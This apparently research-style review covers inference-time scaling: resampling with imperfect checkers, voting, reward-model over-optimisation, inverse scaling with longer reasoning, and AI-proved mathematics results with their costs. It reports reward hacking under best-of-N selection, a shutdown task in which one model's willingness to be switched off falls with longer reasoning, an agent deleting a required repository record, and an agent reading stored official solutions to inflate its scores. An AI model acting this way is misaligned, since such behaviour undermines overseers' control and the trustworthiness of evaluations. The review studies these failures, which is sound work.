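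*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of imperfect checkers on short programming tasks. It used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a more thorough set to determine whether programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

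Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the same tests more often. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose GPT-4o writes a right program 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% of the time. Then about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. A developer who upgrades the model therefore can't assume that f stays the same.

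Checking each answer several times doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the checks often don't fail independently. It helps only where most judges reject most wrong answers. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the same mathematics benchmark. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

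### Voting

A system without a checker can return the answer that its attempts give most often. Adding attempts makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time.

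As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. Rare correct answers raise coverage but don't change the result of the vote. Brown and colleagues tested voting and selection by a learned scorer on MATH. Coverage passed 98%, but the largest accuracy gain from any selection method between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

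In voting, the right answer can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other answer. A misconception that leads many responses to the same wrong answer is therefore much more damaging than scattered slips. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives a case with 12 wrong responses and a fixed number of right ones, in which expected voting accuracy is 20.5% if the wrong responses all agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

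Users also can't easily tell which problems to leave out of the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions, using two signals that need only a few attempts: how much the answers agree and how uncertain the model is about its next token. Neither signal identified the problems on which voting made results worse, since a model with a confident misconception can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

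### Over-optimising a learned checker

When no exact test exists, developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. The usual method, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. As with the noisy grades on HealthBench, the highest of many scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with N.

Accuracy can then fall as well as flatten. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score for answers unlike the ones the Llama model usually gives kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1%. On the harder set,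 choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%, and adding the reward model's score lowered this to 11.0%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern before reasoning models existed. It used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second to imitate the first. As optimisation against the second model increased, the first model's score rose and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, and proposes hedging by relying less on the highest scores. In tests on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that one form of hedging, choosing at random with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly.

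More data improves the scorer, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K measures how far the system has moved from its ordinary answers. Thinking time raises K. Once K passes log M, more of it gains nothing, and the limit itself rises very slowly: doubling it takes M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted their experiments well, though those also used a large reward model in place of people.

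A learned scorer is sometimes a good choice. In Iyengar's comparison, one that combines many weaker checkers reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. But on GPQA it reached only about 43%, which was lower than the score from calling one judge once.

### Verifier's law and the case against it

If recognition sets the limit, AI should progress fastest where checking is easy. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that any task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions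 can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

The law is about training, but the same properties also help when the model is in use. Training against a reliable check raises p, and using the same check on the model's answers keeps f low. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests in advance.

AI's success on benchmarks supports the law less than it seems to. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them, but adds that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without nearly all of the properties that make a task easy to verify. Because popular benchmarks include so few hard-to-check tasks, they can show that AI does well on checkable tasks but not that it does worse on others.

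John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the underlying intuition that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Much of that intuition comes from a class of problems in computer science called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check. But NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't tell us whether checking is easier for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

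The disagreement affects how far people can rely on AI, because if checking is easy, they can hand work to an AI and judge what comes back. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his difference with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy checking is.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) generalises the counterexample. The more acceptable answers a task has, the easier it is to produce one, but a checker must still deal with every borderline case. The advantage of checking is also doubtful for factual knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models verify facts better than they recall them only after certain amounts of exposure in training, and cites other work in which the advantage was absent or, on other tasks, reversed.

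For a search over many attempts, though, the stopping program is a weak objection, because its p is close to 1 and nobody needs a thousand attempts. A search also doesn't need a checker that can judge every candidate, since it can discard any that the checker fails to confirm. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer but recognises only a tenth of the right ones, the chance of success after k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.1p)^k, which still approaches 100% as k grows. The search needs about ten times as many attempts to get there.

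Wentworth's argument is stronger when a good answer must have no hidden flaws. A reviewer of a large program has to consider every way it could go wrong, and approving it is a mistake if they miss even one flaw. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests using a second model to point out possible bugs, since people find it much easier to confirm a bug than to discover it. That lowers f, provided the second model finds the bugs that matter. But confirming ten bugs doesn't rule out an eleventh, and if the search keeps generating programs until the reviewers have no complaints, it also selects for flaws they can't see.

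### A proof, a program, a business plan and a poem

A mathematical proof fits Wei's law best, at least when the model writes it in a formal language, because a proof checker makes f practically zero. Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to judge. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. Each model agreed with human graders on a larger share of the steps than it had got right when writing them. A model that approved every step would have agreed with the graders only on the share it got right, so the models must have caught some errors. The test does not show that they could certify a whole proof.

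How easy a program is to check depends on what the user needs to know. Wei notes that a team of engineers may take years to build a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether it works. It is harder to tell whether the site leaks private messages, and Wentworth's argument applies there. A test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so extra attempts improve the tested behaviour more reliably than the rest.

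A business plan lacks most of Wei's properties. Wei's closest example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A plan also takes years to play out, usually only once, and luck affects the result. Some parts are easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a licence is required, and extra attempts can remove mistakes there. But the investor is relying mainly on the judgement that customers will come, which is harder to check. Suppose one plan in ten would succeed, and an experienced investor approves all of those and 30% of the others. Then 27% of approved plans would succeed, and asking an AI for a thousand more plans would not change that figure. Wei and Wentworth would probably agree about this case.

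*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is especially easy compared with creating in the arts, because a writer has to search for something both good and new, while a reader only has to respond to it. But readers disagree about what makes a poem good, which breaks Wei's first condition, and a passable poem is easy to produce. The paper accepts that a judge of creative work is only approximate, so choosing by its score raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result. Voting doesn't help, because no two attempts produce the same poem. Having a reader pick the best of ten poems should usually improve on the first draft, but using a reward model to pick from ten thousand risks selecting a poem that scores well because of the model's errors.

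## When longer thinking makes answers worse

Accuracy can fall when a system chooses among too many answers or when a model spends longer on one answer. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls with more thinking time. This effect is hard to demonstrate because difficult problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, and because a model that attempts the same problem twice may succeed once and fail once by chance.

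### Tasks built to mislead

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would make answers worse, and tested nine reasoning models on them. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they prompted the models to think more or less and gave most of them a token budget, while OpenAI's models used their low, medium and high effort settings. In the natural version, the prompt mentioned no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

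| Task | Failure with longer reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects amid irrelevant statistics or code | Claude models get distracted | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with statistics, and to about 80% with code |
| Counting questions worded like famous paradoxes | OpenAI models apply the paradox's complicated solution | o3 did better when extra distractors disguised the paradox |
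| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Models shift from sensible assumptions to misleading features | Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress |
| Logic puzzles with many constraints | Models lose focus and doubt their own deductions | All nine models did worse in their longer answers |
| Questions about being switched off | Self-preservation becomes more prominent | Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% |

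A typical counting question says that someone has an apple and an orange, gives as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers. On the grades task, the problem largely went away when the models were given examples of other students with their real grades, because they could look for similar students instead of guessing what matters.

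The natural version can't show that extra reasoning causes errors. The five answers are to the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why the longer ones are less accurate, but an answer may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong. With five irrelevant statistics, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but there was no similar drop in the controlled version, where the prompt set the reasoning budget. On the logic puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy in the controlled version rose, fell and then recovered. The evidence is stronger for Opus 4 on the counting questions, where accuracy fell in both versions.

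These declines also depend heavily on the task. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on the ordinary arithmetic benchmarks that Gema and colleagues tried. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Opus 4 on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school entrance exam. With thinking turned on, the model got 33 more questions right but missed 7 it had previously answered correctly. Of the 15 safety tasks that Gema and colleagues ran, only the one about being switched off showed a consistent decline, and only for Sonnet 4. On that task, o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%. Even one such case is a reason to run safety tests with both short and long reasoning, since testing with short reasoning alone would have missed Sonnet 4's change.

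### What happens with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on models from 2026. The closest retest is *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which ranked five answers by length in the same way on other benchmarks. Longer answers were worse on some benchmarks and better on others, but when misleading material was added to the prompt, they were worse for every model and benchmark. *Lost in the Noise* also used the natural method, so some answers may have been long because the model was already having trouble.

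Tests that change only the effort setting avoid that problem, but give mixed results. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer use. Raising effort from low to high significantly improved five, left four unchanged and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. That model got into repetitive loops and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates, so a comparison between models would have suggested that more thinking generally makes results worse.

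On *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort lowered Gemini's score from 15.5% to 8.0% but raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% on the same 200 questions. *CaveBench* suggests that, with more effort, a model can pick out more details of an image but still misread them, then carry those errors into its later reasoning.

Longer thinking can also hurt when the situation keeps changing, because a good move can arrive too late. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play the video game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort but 6 at high effort. Its response time more than doubled between low and high effort. The difference is only three tasks, and delay may not fully explain it.

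A more direct way to look for harm is to interrupt the reasoning at intervals and ask for an answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this with six small open models. On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy peaked, and by the end accuracy had fallen by 5.6 to 13.4 points, depending on the model. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the peak is the highest of many noisy estimates, each based on 16 answers. The rest fits a pattern described in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), in which a model reaches the right answer, checks it, abandons it and follows a longer wrong path.

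Training may explain why models differ so much. Agarwal and colleagues argue that some training methods produce models that stay coherent over long reasoning, while others produce models that do better with short reasoning even on hard problems.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

With more thinking, a model can score higher on average and still fail tasks it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort settings on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two benchmarks of work in a computer environment, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, every model failed at its highest setting on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh effort, it lost eight tasks and gained five, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

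Such losses would occur even if effort made no difference. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.8 at either setting. The chance that the low-effort run succeeds and the high-effort run fails is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16.

A fifth of the tasks solved in the first run therefore fail in the second by chance alone. With 89 such tasks, there would be about 14 losses and 14 gains. Real benchmarks produce fewer of both, because they include many tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves. GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains are also consistent with chance, since thirteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly 58% of the time.

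The control for chance is to run the same setting twice and see how often the two runs disagree. In their main experiment on the computer tasks, Sun and colleagues ran each model only once per task at each setting. They report in the abstract that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", but add in a footnote that such reversals occur "at rates comparable to chance". The paper therefore doesn't establish that higher effort made particular tasks harder to solve.

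An appendix uses data from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each setting, and counts a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting fail. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. Four runs reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. If a model solves a task 20% of the time at both settings, there is a 59% chance that at least one run at the lower setting succeeds and a 41% chance that all four at the higher setting fail, so the task looks lost in 24% of comparisons.

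The same appendix material includes a better control, though Sun and colleagues present it for a different purpose. On DeepSWE, one low-effort run and one xhigh run of GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks between them, while two xhigh runs solved 79.9%. Both pairs include an xhigh run, so the difference comes from how many of the tasks that run failed were solved by the other. The pair of xhigh runs did better for all five models in the comparison, by 3 to 14 points. If high effort often caused failures on tasks that low effort could solve, the mixed pair should have done better. High effort may still hurt performance on some individual tasks, but on average, a second high-effort run solved more of the first one's failures than a low-effort run did.

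In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 17 of 25 software tasks at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh, while Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17. All six timeouts and all four empty submissions came at high or xhigh. When the paper reran ten tasks whose outcome had depended on the effort setting, six were solved at both of the settings compared.

Limits on time and money can make high effort look worse. Under the rules Sun and colleagues followed for SWE-Bench Pro, a run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if it passes the tests. Longer runs also give a model more opportunities to do damage. GLM-5.2 passed one Terminal-Bench task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort, when it checked its work more but also rewrote a code repository's history, deleting a record the task required it to keep.

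High effort can also look more helpful than it is. GPT-5.6-sol's score on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 61% at low effort to 77% at xhigh. But the repositories' history contained the official solutions, which the model read on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59% at both settings.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

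In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255. The models had to write out every move without using tools.

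Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew until shortly before their accuracy collapsed, then used fewer, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

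Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. First, River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues scored models as failing those cases. Second, Lawsen argued that models ran out of room to write the moves, or stopped because the list would be too long. When asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

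The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs. The objection about output length explains much less. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about the size where accuracy collapsed. In the corrected version, Lawsen assumed that models write a single list, using ten tokens per move. Eight disks then need about 2,600 tokens, and models would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks.

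Lawsen also argues that models choose to stop early, and one did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Cutting a correct list short would not produce an illegal move. The program test shows that models can reproduce the textbook algorithm, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

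Later tests support parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, the version in which Shojaee and colleagues had reported failures with only three pairs. The hardest case, five pairs with a boat for three, has very few valid solutions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the Tower of Hanoi with a token budget that no answer used up, and also concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

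A system built from such models can get past the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. It gave each move to a separate agent, settled each one by a vote and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. The system used the extra computation to check every small step rather than to produce one long chain of reasoning.

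The original paper still shows that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions unaided, and that they reasoned less once a puzzle was too hard for them. Shojaee and colleagues varied the size of the puzzle rather than the thinking time, so the collapse is not inverse scaling. Their evidence of harm from longer thinking comes from the easiest puzzles, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

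Some newer models still stop early on hard problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and token use fell similarly for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which suggests they abandoned each approach sooner. Raising the token limit wouldn't help a model that stops before reaching it.

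## Mathematics: answers that can be checked exactly

Mathematics seems to reward extra work unusually well when a program keeps a model going after it would have stopped. The statement of a problem and the rules of logic settle the answer, so a solver never has to wait for an event or a measurement. Research mathematicians do need to know what others have proved, but models learn much of that in training. When Adamczewski (2026) gave agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers in *OEIS Open*, Epoch AI's benchmark of open conjectures, their scores didn't improve.

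A long proof also divides into lemmas, smaller statements that a mathematician can prove separately and then reuse. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one on any attempt. If it must prove all ten in a single attempt, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, or about 10,000 lemma proofs. If it can check each lemma and keep the ones that pass, it needs two attempts per lemma on average, or 20 in all. With n lemmas and a chance q of proving each, the expected number of lemma proofs falls from n/qⁿ to n/q. This calculation assumes that the model starts with a list of the lemmas it needs, and finding them is often the hardest part of research.

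Keeping lemmas is safe only if they are correct. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An author can mark gaps with the word "sorry" for other people or AI models to fill, and Lean still checks everything around them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a manager who designs a project while other people fill the gaps.

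Checking proofs takes relatively little time. The proving service *Eureka* (2026) spends 9% of its running time checking proofs in Lean and 86% running the model. It proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which are drawn from an American undergraduate competition, for $0.17 each, including failed attempts.

### Proposing, checking and repairing

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system of this kind. The model edits a file that contains the formal statement and an unfinished proof. After every edit, Lean returns its errors and the goals still to be proved. The model can also test a fragment of a proof or search Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. When the model submits its proof or runs out of turns, a separate program compares the file with the original statement and rejects the proof if it has gaps or added assumptions. After a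 rejection, a language model summarizes the verified progress and failed approaches, and work resumes on the same file.

The loop ends only when the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarising, and another took 95 hours.

This persistence addresses models' tendency to stop early on hard problems. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Anthropic's general coding program, Claude Code. It solved 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in the full h1 loop, which makes it continue after a rejection. Moalla and colleagues also tried six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, each with the same budget. The detailed prompts included an instruction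 not to give up just because a problem was open.

How often the system summarises its history also affects its results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 39 FATE-X problems when it summarised after every turn, 65 after ten turns and 52 after 200. Frequent summaries discard useful context, while very long histories seem to make the model perform worse.

More thinking at each step can even lower the total cost. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at low effort, for $20.63 each, and 99 at high effort, for $5.34 each. High effort cost less because the model needed far fewer rounds of trial and error.

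### The results of 2026 and what they cost

In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which pairs Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In a later analysis, the system's simplest version, a model in a loop with the Lean compiler, also proved all nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

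In August, OpenAI released results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog post that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

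Among results for which the amount of computation is known, the one that used the most came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. An internal OpenAI model proved that it can, by showing that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion output tokens. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

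People steered this effort as it went. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several easier ones. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further trained version of the model partway through.

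OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI's next release, in October, was much cheaper per problem. It consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

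Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. At least one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced.

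In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library checked the 17 million lines of formal proof within a day. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed the cost of the proof, but it did disclose the size of an earlier attempt in August, which produced only a partial result. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, that attempt used 31 million output tokens and about 60 subagents, and went through 650 failed ideas.

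### Binder's estimates

In a December 2 blog post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimated how many arithmetic operations such results took. The estimates cover the computation used on each problem but not the computation used to train the models. Binder calls them highly uncertain because the companies publish little, and inconsistently.

| | Problems with data | Mean operations | Lowest to highest | Mean cost |
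|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solving | 9 | 2.7×10¹⁹ | 1.6×10¹⁸ to 8.0×10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Formalising in Lean | 49 | 2.3×10²⁰ | 2.5×10¹⁸ to 2.0×10²¹ | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5×10²³ | – | $2.7 million |

Navier–Stokes took about 24,000 times as many operations as the mean of the other nine problems, and Binder treats it as an outlier. Including it as the tenth problem in the first row would make the mean about 2,400 times higher, so the "typical" number of operations depends heavily on whether it is included.

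Formalising a solution took, on average, about eight times as much computation as finding one. Checking a finished Lean proof takes little computation, but writing an argument in enough detail for Lean to accept it takes a lot. The two averages come from different numbers of problems, so the ratio may not hold for any particular one. It may well be reversed for Navier–Stokes, where the search took 88 hours and the formalisation took 17.

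### Why the costs are not a returns curve

We can't predict what another tenfold increase in thinking time would achieve by plotting these figures against problem difficulty, mainly because the figures come from successful attempts. If a developer stops every attempt at three hours, no success can take longer than that, even if a thirty-hour attempt would have solved twice as many problems.

Leaving out failures also understates the resources each result took. Adamczewski gave models up to $50 for each of 492 open conjectures. Opus 4.8 resolved 147 at an average of $10 each, but failed attempts typically used the full $50. If all 345 failures did, they would have cost $17,250, bringing total spending to about $127 per resolved conjecture. OpenAI hasn't given a comparable figure for its October release. If the failed attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, each of the 372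 results took the equivalent of about 32 hours of thinking rather than three.

The published costs also come from different models working on different problems, and almost none of those problems have results recorded at more than one budget. Nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have solved Navier–Stokes, or whether the model that finished the run could have solved it alone in a week. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after the failed August attempt, and by then the models had changed and the spending probably had too.

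### Experiments that vary the budget

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment by Google DeepMind on its Gemini Deep Think system, which explores several ideas in parallel and can therefore use more or less computation on demand. The system attempted 30 problems similar to those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, once each at every level of computation and without tools, and human experts graded its proofs. Scores rose substantially as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then plateaued.

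On PhD-level exercises, scores followed a similar curve but were much lower. Mathematicians who assessed the system found that mistakes and invented facts held it back on the longer arguments that research requires. Feng and colleagues concluded that more thinking time alone wouldn't be enough.

The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the July 2025 version on the olympiad problems. Feng and colleagues then built Aletheia, an agent in which one part writes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises. Aletheia works in ordinary prose, so its checker can be wrong, but it still scored 93% on the olympiad problems, higher than Deep Think with the same underlying model at any level of computation tested. The earlier plateau was therefore not caused by the problems themselves. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long line of reasoning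 may make a wrong answer look well supported, which would explain why a separate check helps.

Aletheia gave solutions to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. People have to read its proofs because there is no exact checker, so Aletheia saves them time when it reports that it could not solve a problem.

With Lean as the checker, the curves keep rising over the ranges researchers have tested. Adamczewski's open conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and a model could resolve one by proving or disproving it. The share resolved grew by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau by $200 per conjecture. The curve is based on how much each run had spent when it succeeded, so it only approximates what separate runs with smaller budgets would have achieved. The agents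 also knew their budgets and may have paced themselves.

Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 44%, on a random 100 of the conjectures with $200 each. Opus 4.8 scored 30% on the full set with $50 each. At 10 points per tenfold increase in spending, the fourfold larger budget should explain only about 6 of the 14 points between them. The newer model and chance variation in the smaller sample could explain the rest. If that rate held, reaching 54% would take $2,000 per conjecture and reaching 64% would take $20,000.

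The results of Moalla and colleagues imply a similar slope on 100 formal research problems that already have informal solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a cap of $25 per problem and 73 with a cap of $150, a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in spending. The cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50 at about $0.30 and 64 at $4.89, a gain of 11 to 12 points per tenfold increase. These slopes are about a third of the one Ord found on easier benchmarks, but close to the 11.7 points on FrontierMath in AISI's study.

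Moalla and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved. One long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. On a sixth problem, all sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out, so more thinking in the same loop would not have helped. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which uses the same model, solved that problem.

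### The unsolved nine tenths

OpenAI's model produced no result on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems in the October release. These failures don't show whether more or longer attempts would have succeeded. If results on these problems increased with computation at the same rate as on the integer-sequence conjectures, which nobody has tested, ten times the computation would produce about 400 more results and still leave 80% of the problems open.

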